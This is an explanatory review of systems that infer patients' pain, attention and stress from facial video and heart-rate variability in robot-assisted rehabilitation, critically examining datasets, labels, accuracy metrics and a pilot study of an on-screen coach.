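# Detecting pain, attention and stress in patients from facial video and heart-rate variability

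## What does such a system measure, and how does it work from sensor to response?

Some computer-guided therapy systems monitor the patient as well as the exercise. A camera films the face, a sensor detects the heartbeat, and software uses the two to infer whether the patient is in pain, has stopped paying attention or is under stress. The system may then change the exercise or speak to the patient. The software uses facial expression to detect pain and gaze direction to detect attention. For stress, it commonly uses heart-rate variability (HRV), which is how much the time between successive heartbeats varies. This research is part of affective computing, the branch of computer science that studies how to recognise and respond to human feelings.

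These inferences come from classifiers, programs that take in a picture or a row of numbers and return one of a few fixed answers, such as "pain" or "no pain". Developers train a classifier on many examples labeled with the right answer, then test it on examples they held back. How far the result can be trusted depends a good deal on where the labels came from and whose faces and heartbeats were recorded.

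### What a therapist watches for

Neurorehabilitation, the retraining of movement after damage to the nervous system, shows why there is demand for such systems. Arora, Prajod and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 therapists across Italy for *Socially Interactive Agents for Robotic Neurorehabilitation Training*. In every session, these therapists use exercise scores and behaviour to gauge the patient's attention, engagement, stress and pain, and set the amount of exercise accordingly. If a patient cannot reach a given score, the task is probably too hard, and the therapist helps. If a patient manages the exercise but after a while grows talkative and performs worse, interest has probably faded, and the therapist changes the exercise. Because scores are poor in both cases, therapists rely on behaviour to tell whether the patient is struggling and needs more support or is bored and needs more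 challenge.

Neurological patients often lose attention, so knowing how long they can hold it helps therapists set the dose of therapy. Therapists can rely on most adults to work through a dull exercise because they want to improve, but they cannot expect this of children.

All of this requires a therapist in the room, and there are too few therapists to provide the intensity of practice that recovery needs. Developers have therefore turned to robots and on-screen coaches that patients could use at home. *Adaptive Optimal Control for Avatar-Guided Motor Rehabilitation in Virtual Reality* (2025) reports that over half of patients cannot attend regular clinic sessions, and describes an avatar that guides stroke patients through movements at home while clinicians monitor them. The avatar adapts to the patient's performance, but performance is only part of what the Italian therapists consider,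 and one of them complained that current robots "require the patient to adapt to them instead of the opposite". A machine that coaches a patient without a therapist in the room needs some substitute for the rest of the therapist's judgement, and the detectors of pain, attention and stress are an attempt to provide it.

### States, signs and reference labels

A camera records a grimace or a sideways glance, and an electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical trace of the heartbeat, records a change of rhythm. The system has to infer pain, attention or stress from these signs because no sensor records the states themselves. It can therefore report a state that the patient is not in or miss one that the patient is in.

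Both failures occur in BioVid, a public collection of short videos of 87 volunteers receiving painful heat on some trials and none on others. *Using Explainable AI to Identify Differences Between Clinical and Experimental Pain Detection* left out 20 of the volunteers, on the advice of the dataset's creators, because their faces showed no visible reaction to the heat. About a fifth of the pain-free test images showed closed eyes, which usually go with pain in another pain dataset.

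Measuring attention poses a similar problem because people can look at something without attending to it. In *Gaze-based Attention Recognition for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Prajod, Lavit Nicora and colleagues (2023) filmed eight people assembling gearboxes alongside a robot and ran a gaze detector on the video. While waiting for the robot, people often gazed idly at the half-finished part on the table. The detector counted this as attention to the work because they were looking at the part.

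Different signs of a patient's state can agree only loosely. *Understanding patient experience during Lokomat rehabilitation in children and adolescents* (Chiappini, Malerba and colleagues, 2026) reports on 42 young patients who were training to walk in a motorised exoskeleton. The study came from an Italian rehabilitation institute that also contributed to the system of Arora and colleagues. The researchers collected the patients' own answers, ratings by the therapists, and heart and skin signals from a wristband. Between the first and last recorded sessions, the therapists came to see the patients as more assertive, relaxed and quiet, but the HRV statistics did not change significantly. The patients' own answers before training leaned, if anything, towards more worry and fear by the last session, though the researchers did not test that trend.

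Chiappini and colleagues also correlated the changes in body signals with the changes in therapists' ratings. The significant correlations were all weak, between 0.25 and 0.33 in size, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even these may overstate the relationship, because the study tested 396 pairs (33 body measures against 12 rating items). Of these, 26 passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, and about 20 would pass by chance. Chiappini and colleagues suggest that the patients' movement during training may have made the readings less accurate. This is plausible, and movement would cause the same problem for any system that takes such readings during exercise.

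If a patient's state can't be measured directly, developers still need a reference label, which they treat as the right answer when training and scoring a detector. There are three kinds of reference label.

A self-report is the patient's own statement of what they feel, such as a pain score from 0 to 10. It is the closest of the three to the state itself, but not everyone can give one. Chiappini and colleagues judged their young patients' questionnaire answers too unreliable for statistical analysis. Experts told Arora and colleagues that, for children with cognitive disabilities, the most workable label is the opinion of a therapist who has known the child for years.

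A detector may be trained on an observer's rating, which need not come from someone who knows the patient and is often a coding of the face. In the UNBC-McMaster shoulder pain database, which shows 25 people with shoulder pain moving their arms, every image has a score calculated from particular facial movements, called action units. A detector trained on these images learns to reproduce that coding. An open mouth is part of some people's pain expression, but the score does not count it, so an image of someone in pain with an open mouth can be labelled "no pain".

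The remaining option is to label the data by what the experimenter did, such as the heat applied to the skin or the task set. BioVid uses temperature as the label. Most stress datasets in this field are also labeled by what the experimenter did, and these labels can differ widely from what people felt. *On the Generalizability of ECG-based Stress Detection Models* (Prajod and André, 2022) used a dataset in which office workers wrote reports under time pressure or with emails interrupting them. Both conditions are labeled as stress, although the workers did not report feeling stressed in either.

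A detector learns to predict the label it is trained on. Costantini (2024) trained classifiers on body signals from robot-assisted walking therapy, some to predict engagement as patients perceived it and others as therapists perceived it. The best scores were nearly identical, 95.6% and 95.4% on a measure called F1 (explained below). A classifier can therefore closely match either view, but its score doesn't measure whether patient and therapist agreed.

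### One complete system

Arora and colleagues described their system, the Empathetic Neurorehabilitation Trainer, in a June 2024 preprint and in a revised journal article that November, *Socially interactive agents for robotic neurorehabilitation training* (2024). It is a useful example because they built every part, from webcam to spoken remark, and reported how they made each one.

The user holds the handle of PlanArm2, a small robot that moves in a flat plane, and steers it along a line, circle or infinity sign shown on a screen. If the handle strays too far from the path, the robot pushes it back. The screen also shows Lydia, an animated coach with a synthetic voice. A webcam films the user's face while a chest strap records the ECG.

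A face detector finds the face in each video frame, crops it and scales it to 224 by 224 pixels. Two image classifiers then receive the same cropped image. Both use VGG16, a standard neural network for images. Because training data is scarce, both also use transfer learning, which means training a network on a large dataset for a related task and then adjusting it on a small dataset for the task at hand.

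To detect attention, Arora and colleagues used the method from the gearbox study, with gaze estimation as the related task. The network first learns to estimate the angle of a person's gaze using ETH-XGaze, a collection of over a million images of 110 people. Arora and colleagues then replaced its final layer with one that chooses between "screen" and "away", and trained that layer on about 200 images of five people aged 18 to 30. Attention here means looking at the screen, so a user who stares at it while thinking about something else counts as attentive.

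For pain, the related task was emotion recognition. The network first learned to sort faces from a large collection called AffectNet into eight categories, such as happy, afraid or neutral. The researchers then retrained the whole network on images from both the shoulder pain database and BioVid to classify faces as "pain" or "no pain".

Each classifier labels every frame using that frame alone. A blink can look the same in a single frame as eyes held shut for ten seconds, so a later step has to detect anything that depends on duration.

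The heartbeat takes longer to analyse. The software locates the R peak, the sharp spike that each beat leaves in the ECG, and measures the R-R intervals between successive peaks. It calculates 22 HRV statistics from 60 seconds of these intervals. One, RMSSD, is the root mean square of the differences between successive intervals, which is large when neighbouring beats are unevenly spaced. Because people differ in their resting heart rhythm, the software uses the first five minutes of recording as the user's baseline and rescales later values by the baseline minimum and maximum. A support vector machine, a type of classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of data points, then classifies the user as stressed or not stressed.

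The image classifiers can produce a result from the first frame, but the stress detector needs five minutes of baseline and then another minute of heartbeats. It therefore produces no result for roughly the first six minutes, and each result after that describes the preceding minute. How much of a session this delay takes up depends on the session's length, on which the two versions of the article differ. The preprint gives about 15 minutes as the total training time per person, while the journal version gives about 15 minutes for each of three sessions.

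All three outputs go to the software that scripts Lydia's behaviour. When one exceeds its threshold, Lydia tells the user what the system has detected and suggests a remedy, such as taking a break. Arora and colleagues do not state in the text what the thresholds are, or how many frames of apparent pain trigger a remark. This omission matters because the two classifiers each produce a result for every frame, and the rule that turns thousands of results into one remark largely determines how often the coach interrupts and how often those interruptions are mistaken.

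It is also unclear when the system makes the remark, which matters because a suggestion to rest is much more useful to someone while they are in pain than ten minutes later. In one passage, found in the journal version but not the preprint, the system responds after the session in which it detected the signal. Another passage, found in both versions, can be read as describing Lydia speaking during the exercise.

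Arora and colleagues' design includes two components that the system they tested lacked. A "therapy manager" would use the inferred states to choose the next exercise and its difficulty, and a learning component would learn from a physiotherapist how to treat the particular patient. In the journal version, Arora and colleagues list automatic adjustment of difficulty as future work. A wrong inference in the tested system therefore leads to a misplaced remark but does not change the exercise. Other designs connect inference and exercise more closely. Paglialonga, Simeone and Tortora (2025), in *AI-CARE*, describe an arm-training robot that detects physical and cognitive stress and generates interventions tailored to the patient.

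The journal version also reports practical problems that the preprint left out. The chest strap works only in the right position and in direct contact with the skin, so fitting it takes time before each session. The face detector needs the whole face in the frame, and it failed when people moved about or when loose hair covered part of the face. The remedies were a wider camera angle and tied-back hair. Missing frames may distort the results because they may not occur at random. The detector is liable to lose a user who turns fully away from the screen or doubles over, which may be when the user is inattentive or in pain.

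### What the accuracy figures measure

Arora and colleagues report one figure for each detector, and the figures are the same in both versions.

| Detector | Training data | Reference label | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Gaze network, adjusted on about 200 images of 5 people | Where the person was looking | Leave-one-subject-out | 84.6% |
| Pain | Emotion network, retrained on two merged pain datasets | Facial coding (shoulder pain) or applied heat (BioVid) | Held-back part of the same two datasets | 78% |
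| Stress | HRV statistics from 15 people in WESAD, a public stress dataset | Task: public speaking and mental arithmetic, against rest and funny videos | Leave-one-subject-out | 87% |

None of the three detectors was trained on people's own reports of what they felt, or on data from neurorehabilitation patients. Prajod and André, with this application in mind, point out that collecting stress data from these patients faces an ethical obstacle, because someone would have to put them under stress during their therapy.

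Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. It is easy to misread because it depends on how common each answer is in the test. If a patient is in pain for one minute in ten, a program that always outputs "no pain" is 90% accurate but never detects pain.

Sensitivity, the share of true cases that a detector catches, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out, avoid this problem. Arora and colleagues give neither for their pain detector, but Prajod, Huber and André had earlier trained separate detectors on the same two datasets and reported enough to work out both. Their shoulder-pain detector, tested on people from the shoulder database whom it had not been trained on, had a sensitivity of 88%, a specificity of 71% and an accuracy of 83%. That accuracy is much less impressive than it looks, because their figures also imply that nearly seven in ten of the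 test images showed pain, so a program that always answered "pain" would have been right almost 70% of the time.

F1 is a compromise between two quantities. Recall is another name for sensitivity. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean is low if either quantity is low, so a detector that rarely reports pain gets a low F1 for pain. A detector that always reports pain gets a low F1 only where pain is uncommon. In the shoulder-pain test, where most images show pain, answering "pain" every time would earn an F1 of about 0.82. Researchers often calculate F1 for each answer separately and average the results, which gives the rarer answer equal weight. This would cut the 0.82 to about 0.41, because the F1 for "no pain" would be zero. Prajod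 and André, whose method the trainer's stress detector follows, report an accuracy of 87.1% and an averaged F1 of 0.832. An averaged F1 below the accuracy would be expected from a detector that does less well on the rarer answer.

All these figures depend on whom the developers tested. In a leave-one-subject-out test, they train on all participants but one, test on that one, and repeat until they have tested on everyone. For the trainer's attention detector, this meant five rounds, each with four people to train on and about 40 images of the fifth to test on. Separating people this way matters because a classifier can score well by recognising a person whose images are in both the training and the test data. But a single unusual face noticeably shifts an average over five people. In the gearbox study, Prajod and colleagues ran the same kind of test with eight people, and accuracy ranged from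 83% for one person to 99% for another.

The 78% figure for pain comes from a fixed split that Arora and colleagues took from Prajod, Huber and André. This split also keeps the people used for training out of the test set, which has four people from the shoulder database and 15 from BioVid. Prajod, Huber and André made the split after excluding the 20 BioVid volunteers who showed no reaction. If Arora and colleagues kept that exclusion, as their description suggests, the 78% applies to people whose faces respond to pain and is weak evidence about anyone else.

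Leave-one-subject-out tests and fixed splits both measure how well a detector works on a new person when the camera, lighting and source of pain stay the same. Home use brings new conditions. The closest laboratory equivalent is a cross-dataset test, in which developers train a detector on one dataset and test it on another, recorded with other people, equipment or tasks. When Prajod, Huber and André tested their shoulder-pain detector on the BioVid images, its accuracy fell from 83% to 59%, where guessing would give about 50%. Its sensitivity, the share of pain it detected, rose slightly to 90%, so that figure alone would have suggested an improvement. But its specificity fell from 71% to 28%, meaning it labelled nearly three quarters of the pain-free faces as being in pain.

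Arora and colleagues report no cross-dataset test of their three detectors, although they considered generalization when designing them. They used HRV statistics for stress because Prajod and André had found that models using these statistics carried over to a second dataset better than networks given raw ECG, though every method they tried did poorly there. For pain, merging the two datasets gave the network more varied training data, but it meant they could not train on one dataset and test on the other.

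### The pilot with 18 students

Arora and colleagues tested the complete trainer on 18 healthy students, 12 men and six women aged 22 to 33. Each completed three sessions of one exercise, with Lydia on the screen and the detectors running. The researchers recorded how far the handle strayed from the ideal path, how far it travelled and how long the exercise took, and combined these into an index in which lower scores are better. Afterwards the students filled in a questionnaire.

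Excluding two outliers, the index fell over the three sessions, and most students did best in the last. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that the coach, Lydia, did not distract anyone, but the evidence is weak because people get better at tracing circles with practice and no group practised without her. The improvement might have been larger without Lydia.

The questionnaire results were favourable. In the journal version, all 18 students agreed to some degree that Lydia was engaging, 17 gave her effect on their engagement one of the top two ratings, and 17 reported no negative effect on their performance. The article calls this "compelling statistical evidence" that the coach increased engagement, which claims too much for one group's opinions after a single trial of something new. The journal version adds the percentages but omits the student comments quoted in the preprint. One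 student had felt more motivated "knowing that someone was watching me", while another "felt a little intimidated at times and felt judged". One uneasy user in 18 is not many, but a system that infers people's inner states and tells them so might be expected to cause this reaction, and it would be worth knowing how common it is among patients.

The pilot did not test the detectors. Arora and colleagues did not ask the students during the exercise whether they were in pain, distracted or stressed, and did not compare the detectors' output with anyone's judgement. They do not report how often Lydia announced a detected state, or whether those announcements were correct. Healthy students tracing shapes for a few minutes would also have felt little pain, so even a full record of the pain detector's output would mostly have shown false alarms.

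No patients took part either. A stroke can weaken one side of the face, and neurological patients may move, look and tire differently from students in their twenties. For the journal version, the researchers interviewed three neurorehabilitation experts, who thought the idea was relevant but wanted a therapist to keep checking that patients, especially children, do the exercises correctly at home. Arora and colleagues plan a study in which one group of patients would train with the coach and another without it.

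## How is pain read from a face?

A pain detector treats certain facial expressions as signs of pain, and which expressions it uses largely determines whose pain it detects. Some researchers wrote a rule specifying which facial movements count and by how much, while others trained neural networks on labelled faces without specifying the movements. Networks are now the dominant approach, but the written rule still matters because it supplies the labels for one of the main datasets.

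### Action units and the pain score

The written rule builds on the Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen devised to describe expressions without interpreting them. *A Non-Invasive Approach for Facial Action Unit Extraction* (Bouazizi, Feghoul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's 32 action units, each the movement of a particular muscle or muscle group. A trained coder grades each unit from 0 (no movement) to 5 (the strongest movement).

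The Prkachin and Solomon pain score uses six of these movements:

pain score = brow lowering + the larger of (cheek raising, lid tightening) + the larger of (nose wrinkling, upper-lip raising) + eye closure

Eye closure is scored 0 or 1 and the other movements 0 to 5, so the total ranges from 0 to 16. Taking the larger score in each pair avoids counting nearly the same movement twice. Cheek raising and lid tightening, for example, both come from the ring of muscle around the eye.

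For example, a hypothetical patient lifts a stiff arm with her eyes open, and a coder rates her face 3 for brow lowering, 2 for cheek raising, 4 for lid tightening, 1 for nose wrinkling and 0 for upper-lip raising. The formula uses only the higher of the cheek and lid ratings and the higher of the nose and lip ratings, so her score is 3 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 8. Shutting her eyes would raise it to 9. A gasp would not change it, because upper-lip raising is the only mouth movement in the formula.

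If the therapist tells a joke and the patient smiles broadly, raising her cheeks to an intensity of 3 and moving nothing else on the list, she scores 3. Whether that counts as pain depends on the cut-off researchers choose. *Pain in 3D* (2025), which generates artificial faces for training detectors, considers cut-offs of 1, 2 and 3. Her smile would count as pain at all three, and closed eyes on an otherwise blank face would count at a cut-off of 1.

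Coding by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Bouazizi and colleagues' software places 478 points on the face and estimates eight action units from their positions. It detects the main action units with an F1 of 79%, and its intensity estimates have a typical error of 0.66 on the 0-to-5 scale. A pain classifier using these estimates was nearly as accurate on the BP4D+ dataset as one using the full set of human-coded action units (91.2% against 92.1%).

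### Who was in pain, and what hurt them

Four datasets come up repeatedly in this research.

| Dataset | People | Source of pain | Label used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNBC-McMaster | 25 people with shoulder pain | Moving the shoulder | Pain score of each frame |
| BioVid | 87 healthy adults aged 20 to 65 | Heat on the right arm | Heat level during each 5.5-second clip |
| X-ITE | Healthy adults | Heat and electric current, in short bursts and for longer | Type and strength of the stimulus |
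| AI4Pain | 65 volunteers aged 17 to 52 | Electric current on the forearm and hand | Strength of the current during each 10-second clip |

Of the four datasets, only UNBC-McMaster shows patients. They moved both their painful shoulder and their healthy one, and *Automated Pain Detection from Facial Expressions using FACS* (2018) reports 200 videos with 48,398 coded frames. Both the patients and an observer also rated the pain, but *Pain Intensity Estimation from Mobile Video Using 2D and 3D Facial Keypoints* (2020) notes that these ratings apply to whole videos. A developer can therefore train on 48,398 facial scores but only 200 self-reports, which helps explain why the facial scores are popular.

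For each volunteer, the BioVid experimenters first found the temperature at which heat became painful and the temperature the volunteer could no longer tolerate. These became the lowest and highest of four pain levels, with a cap of 50.5°C. Each person then received 20 four-second bursts at each level in random order, and the experimenters took 20 more recordings at a harmless 32°C. Because the levels were set only once for each person, the labels would not change if someone's skin grew more sensitive or they got used to the heat.

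AI4Pain uses each person's pain threshold and tolerance in much the same way, but with an electrical nerve stimulator instead of the heater. Its volunteers sat with both arms resting on a table (Kyprakis, Gkikas and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Analysis of Pain Localization via Explainable Computational Modeling*). None had a known history of neurological disorder or chronic pain, so the sample excludes most of the people a rehabilitation system is meant to help.

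X-ITE, which *Intelligent Sight and Sound* (2022) lists among the main facial pain datasets, is useful because it includes prolonged pain. A sore joint may hurt for minutes during an exercise, whereas BioVid's volunteers endured at most four seconds of pain at a time.

Newer tools still depend on this kind of data. *OpenAHBU*, a free toolkit released in November 2026 for analysing facial behaviour, bases its pain function on BioVid and on MIntPAIN, a dataset in which 20 people received electric shocks.

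### How a blank face gets the label "pain"

BioVid's labels depend on the temperature applied, so a clip of someone whose face doesn't move at the highest heat is labelled "pain", while a nearly identical clip of the same person at 32°C is labelled "no pain". A network that learns from both is trained to assign opposite labels to almost the same picture.

*Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition* (2025) uses only the pain-free clips and those at the highest heat level, because faces barely move at the lower levels. It also cuts the first two seconds from each high-heat clip, since the expression has usually not appeared by then. These choices make the training data cleaner, but they also make the test easier than real use, which includes mild pain and the first seconds of a reaction.

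The effect of the blank faces on accuracy can be estimated. Suppose that the 20 volunteers whom BioVid's creators advise leaving out show no reaction on their faces. A detector that uses only the face would do no better than chance on their clips, getting about half of them right. Even if it were perfect on the other 67 people, its overall accuracy would be (67 + 10) / 87, or 88.5%. The real limit might be higher if networks detect movements too slight for people to see, or lower if expressive people do not grimace every time.

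Results for individual volunteers are consistent with this. *CLIP-AUTT* (Osama, 2026) reports the accuracy of seven methods on ten people from BioVid. The best method, which adapts to each new person during the test, averages 81.5%. It is right every time for two of the ten and exactly half the time for two others, which is what a detector scores if it gives the same answer to every clip. The other six methods also score exactly 50% on those two people. If their pain does not show on their faces, a better network seems unlikely to improve their results much.

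In the UNBC-McMaster dataset, a patient who is in pain but keeps a straight face gets a pain score of 0, and a detector that reproduces that score is counted as correct.

### From single frames to video

Many learned detectors, like the one in the rehabilitation trainer, start from a network that already recognises emotions. In *Multimodal automatic assessment of acute pain through facial videos*, Gkikas, Tachos and colleagues (2024) tested how much the emotion training contributes. Their network first learned to recognise people's identities, and one version then learned emotions from four more collections of faces. The emotion training brought a modest gain, so most of the network's accuracy apparently did not depend on it. Accuracy on BioVid rose from 72.6% to 74.3% when the network had to tell no pain from the highest heat, and from 31.2% to 33.3% when it had to choose among all five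 heat levels.

A single frame cannot show how an expression develops, so this system also analyzes movement. It turns each of the 138 frames in a BioVid clip into a list of numbers, and a second network, a transformer, processes the whole series to produce one result for the clip. Gkikas and colleagues also left out the standard step of digitally rotating every face upright, after noticing that it removed head movements, which are a sign of pain.

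Their best version is far too slow for live use. It needed about 130 seconds on a laptop processor to judge 5.5 seconds of video, although a simpler version took 26 seconds. Speed is less of an obstacle now. *ReFace* (Gkikas, Fang and colleagues, 2026) takes 30 frames from a ten-second clip, cuts each face into quarters and feeds them to a network that needs about six milliseconds on a graphics processor. A coach using it would still have to wait for the ten seconds of video.

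### What the detectors score

Accuracy figures for pain detectors run from about 35% to above 90%, mostly because the tasks differ. Guessing gets 50% right when there are two equally common answers, and 20% when there are five. The table also includes three systems not yet described. *PainFormer* (2025) is a large network trained on 10.9 million samples, including faces and body signals, before any training on pain data. *Dual-stream transformer approach for pain assessment using visual-physiological data modeling* (Nguyen, 2025) combines video with body or brain signals. *Few-Shot Learning for Personalised Automated Pain Assessment* (Hihn, Eisawy and colleagues, 2026) uses only the ECG and skin conductance, which rises as a person sweats.

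| System | Task | Input | Guessing | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PainFormer* | BioVid: no pain or highest heat | Video | 50% | Leave-one-subject-out, 87 people | 76.3% |
| Osama | BioVid: no pain or highest heat | Video | 50% | 10 people, with adjustment to each | 81.5% |
| Hihn and colleagues | BioVid: no pain or highest heat | ECG and skin conductance | 50% | Leave-one-subject-out, 87 people | 85.8% |
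| Hihn and colleagues | BioVid: no pain or lowest heat | ECG and skin conductance | 50% | Leave-one-subject-out, 87 people | 61.3% |
| Hihn and colleagues | BioVid: all five levels | ECG and skin conductance | 20% | Leave-one-subject-out, 87 people | 35.5% |
| Nguyen | BioVid: no, medium or highest heat | Video | 33% | 17 held-out people | 50.6% |
| Nguyen | AI4Pain: no, low or high pain | Video | 50% | 12 held-out people | 79.0% |
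| Gkikas and colleagues (2026) | AI4Pain: no, low or high pain | Video | 33% to 48% | 12 held-out people | 56.0% |

Video models' results on the easiest BioVid task have changed little recently. A 2024 system by Gkikas and colleagues reached 77.1%, slightly higher than *PainFormer* a year later. Two older video studies in their comparison report about 86%, but most results on this task fall between 70% and 79%.

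Milder pain is much harder to detect. In Hihn and colleagues' study, accuracy drops from 85.8% to 61.3% when the lowest heat level replaces the highest, even though the lowest level is by definition the point at which each participant starts to feel pain. A therapist would often want to know about this milder pain before it gets worse.

The two AI4Pain rows describe different tests, so the large gap between their scores does not show that one video system is far better than the other. Nguyen added clips from rest periods until "no pain" made up half the data, so a program that always answered "no pain" would score 50%. The system recognised almost all of the pain-free clips but was much worse at telling low pain from high. With brain signals added, it scored 83.9% overall, with 100% on the pain-free clips, 69% on low pain and 66% on high pain. A perfect score on one class is unusual in this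 field, so something besides pain may have set the rest clips apart.

*ReFace* does not state how common each answer is in its test. *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* (2025) counts 780 low-pain, 780 high-pain and 65 pain-free recordings in AI4Pain, or 12, 12 and 1 per person. If the 12 test participants each contributed that mix, there were 300 recordings, and a program that always answered "low pain" would be right 48% of the time. The published scores of 56.00%, 55.67% and 49.67% are consistent with this total, since each corresponds to a whole number of recordings out of 300. In that case, *ReFace* beats a fixed answer by eight percentage points and the previous best result, 55.69%, by about one recording.

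Results on UNBC-McMaster are also often reported as the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen pain example a higher score than a randomly chosen pain-free one, so random guessing would give 0.5. *Pain in 3D* lists three video models with areas of 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93 at a cut-off of 1, but the first two have F1 scores of only 0.55 and 0.59. A detector can rank frames well and still classify them poorly once a threshold for reporting pain is set, especially as most frames in the archive are pain-free.

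### What heart signals add

The 2024 system of Gkikas and colleagues provides a fairly direct test of whether adding heart rate to facial video improves pain detection. On BioVid's two-answer task, video alone scored 77.1%, heart rate alone 67.0% and the two together 82.7%. On the five-level task, the scores were 35.4%, 31.2% and 39.8%. Adding heart rate to video therefore raised the score by about five and a half points on the first task and four on the second. Some of this gain may come from differences in training, because the researchers altered the training images more heavily for the video-only model than for the combined one.

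The heart signal here was heart rate, summarized as five values per 5.5-second clip, not heart-rate variability, which needs a longer recording. A stress detector that uses a minute of heartbeats therefore cannot simply pass its output to a pain detector of this kind.

An earlier system by Huang and colleagues, which *PainFormer* cites, needed no heart sensor because it estimated the pulse from the face video. Adding this estimate raised accuracy from 77.5% to 88.1%, a bigger gain than the one from a real ECG. This is odd, because accuracy with the estimated pulse alone was only 65%. How the system combined the face and pulse signals may matter more than the quality of the pulse signal.

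In BioVid, skin conductance is more informative than the ECG. *PainFormer* reached 89.0% with skin conductance alone and 75.5% with the ECG. Adding video to skin conductance only raised the result to 89.1%. On these figures, a system that measures skin conductance could leave out the camera when detecting brief heat pain in a person sitting still.

Adding other signals to video does not improve detection at every pain level. When Nguyen added heart, muscle and skin signals to video on BioVid's three-level task, overall accuracy rose from 50.6% to 54.4%, but the share of medium-heat clips that the system classified correctly fell from 37% to 21%. The improvement came from clips at the lowest and highest levels.

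All these volunteers were at rest while in pain. Exercise speeds up the heart and makes people sweat whether or not anything hurts, so body signals could lose much of their advantage in a therapy session.

### Heart and face under a pressure cuff

One recent experiment did record people while they performed tasks. Torres and Elsayed (2026), in *Facial micro-movements as a proxy of increasingly erratic heart rate variability*, recruited 45 healthy college-age adults and recorded face and heart at the same time in 21 of them. The participants sat still, connected numbers and letters on paper, pointed repeatedly at a target and fitted pegs into a board. They did all this first without pain and then with a blood pressure cuff on the arm they weren't using, inflated to 200 mmHg for the one to three minutes each task took.

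Torres and Elsayed looked for irregularity in facial movements too small to count as a grimace. Software tracked points on the face in webcam video and calculated how fast they moved. The researchers rescaled the peaks in speed and fitted them with a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve with a shape *a* and a scale *b*. Its mean is *ab* and its variance is *ab*², so the variance divided by the mean is *b*, which they used to measure noise. They did the same with the R-R intervals, the times between heartbeats. For each person, they then subtracted the noise without pain from the noise during pain, and compared the change around the eyes with the change in the R-R intervals.

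The two changes were closely correlated. According to the abstract, R², the share of the differences between people that a straight line accounts for, was 0.84 for tasks that relied on touch and 0.77 for those that demanded more memory and thought. The discussion gives slightly different figures, 0.84 for pointing and 0.85 for the pegs.

The R² of 0.84 means that people whose hearts became more irregular also tended to have more irregular movement around the eyes. It is not the share of cases in which pain was detected. If the cuff made both signals noisier in half the participants and steadier in the other half, with the two signals always changing in proportion, R² would be 1, yet a rise in facial noise would not show whether the cuff was on. A detection rate would require a rule that classifies each recording as painful or not, and a count of how often the rule is right for people it was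 not built on. Torres and Elsayed report no such test.

Sorting the eye-region recordings by similarity produced eight clusters. In four of them, 96% to 100% of the recordings were pain-free. The other four were mixed, with pain recordings making up at most 64% of any cluster. By this measure, some faces were clearly free of pain, but no cluster clearly showed pain.

The pain-free round always came first, so tiredness and boredom could account for part of the change, and Torres and Elsayed want to reorder the tasks in future work. Facial noise around the eyes also differed between the tasks when nobody was in pain, so a therapy system that relied on this measure might treat a change of exercise as a change in pain.

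### How far the face and the patient agree

Observers can partly judge from a face how much pain a person reports, but mainly when the pain is more than mild. In *Discordant Relationship Between Evaluation of Facial Expression and Subjective Pain Rating*, observers' judgements of faces correlated with participants' own pain ratings overall, but the correlation was significant only among those who rated their pain at 30 or more out of 100. Observers judged that most participants who reported pain below 30 had none. A detector trained on such judgements would learn to miss mild pain, which may partly explain why mild pain is hard to detect from a face by any method.

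People also differ in how much they show at the same level of pain. *The Influence of Executive Functioning on Facial and Subjective Pain Responses* compared older adults by how well they could suppress automatic responses. Those with poor control on one measure made stronger facial expressions than people with average control but gave similar pain scores. A detector that takes a stronger grimace to mean stronger pain would therefore rank them as worse off than people who reported about the same pain. Those with strong inhibition showed less, and their expressions did not increase much as the stimulus grew stronger. The researchers say it is speculative to conclude that observers would underestimate this second group's pain, and I agree, because the study did not match the stimulus to each person's own rating.

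*A child in pain*, a psychologist's review of the field, describes grimaces as mostly automatic but notes that people often hide pain to stay in control and behave as the situation demands. A patient who wants to please a therapist, or who fears that the session will end, has a reason to hide pain.

The grimace also varies. *Pain E-motion Faces Database (PEMF)* found less cheek raising and nose wrinkling in response to a laser than to mechanical pressure. Posed expressions of pain had more brow lowering and lid tightening than real ones, so they would make poor training data. *Smiling in Pain* reports that people in pain quite often pull up the corners of their mouths, both in experiments and in clinics. A network trained on emotion images to associate this movement with happiness might well classify the face as pain-free.

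Self-report is not a fixed standard. In *Vicarious facilitation of facial responses to pain*, participants rated the same heat differently depending on which facial expression they saw on someone else. An on-screen coach with an expressive face might therefore shift the ratings that developers would use to check the system. Still, a rating is the patient's own account, and when the two conflict there is usually little reason to trust the facial expression over the rating.

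### What else looks like pain during therapy

Effort is the most likely source of false alarms in an exercise session. A patient who strains to raise a weak arm may lower the brow and tighten the muscles around the eyes. If a coder graded these movements at 2 and 3, the pain score would be 5 even though the patient felt no pain.

The usual datasets do little to prevent this mistake. The AI4Pain volunteers kept their arms on the table and the BioVid volunteers simply sat through the heat, so the "no pain" examples show people at rest, and a network trained on them never learns that a straining face can be pain-free. The UNBC-McMaster patients did move, including with the healthy shoulder, but their pain labels are based on their facial expressions. If someone grimaced with effort while moving the good arm, the grimace would be labelled as pain, and a detector trained on the data would learn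 to make the same error.

EmoPain is closer to what a developer would need. *EMOPAIN Challenge 2020* (2020) describes recordings of 18 people with chronic lower back pain and 22 healthy people who bent down, reached forward, stood on one leg and got up from a chair. Counting how often a detector reported pain in the healthy group would give a fairly accurate measure of how often it mistakes exertion for pain. None of the systems in the table above came with this kind of test.

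Other expressions also overlap with pain. Bouazizi and colleagues note that nose wrinkling can mean disgust as easily as pain, and on its own it can raise the score by up to 5 points. Concentration often lowers the brow. Speech moves the upper lip, so a patient who counts repetitions aloud or complains about the exercise may briefly match part of the pattern. This is a particular problem for detectors that process one frame at a time, like the one in the trainer with Lydia. A model that uses several seconds of video is more likely to distinguish speech from pain, provided its training data included people talking.

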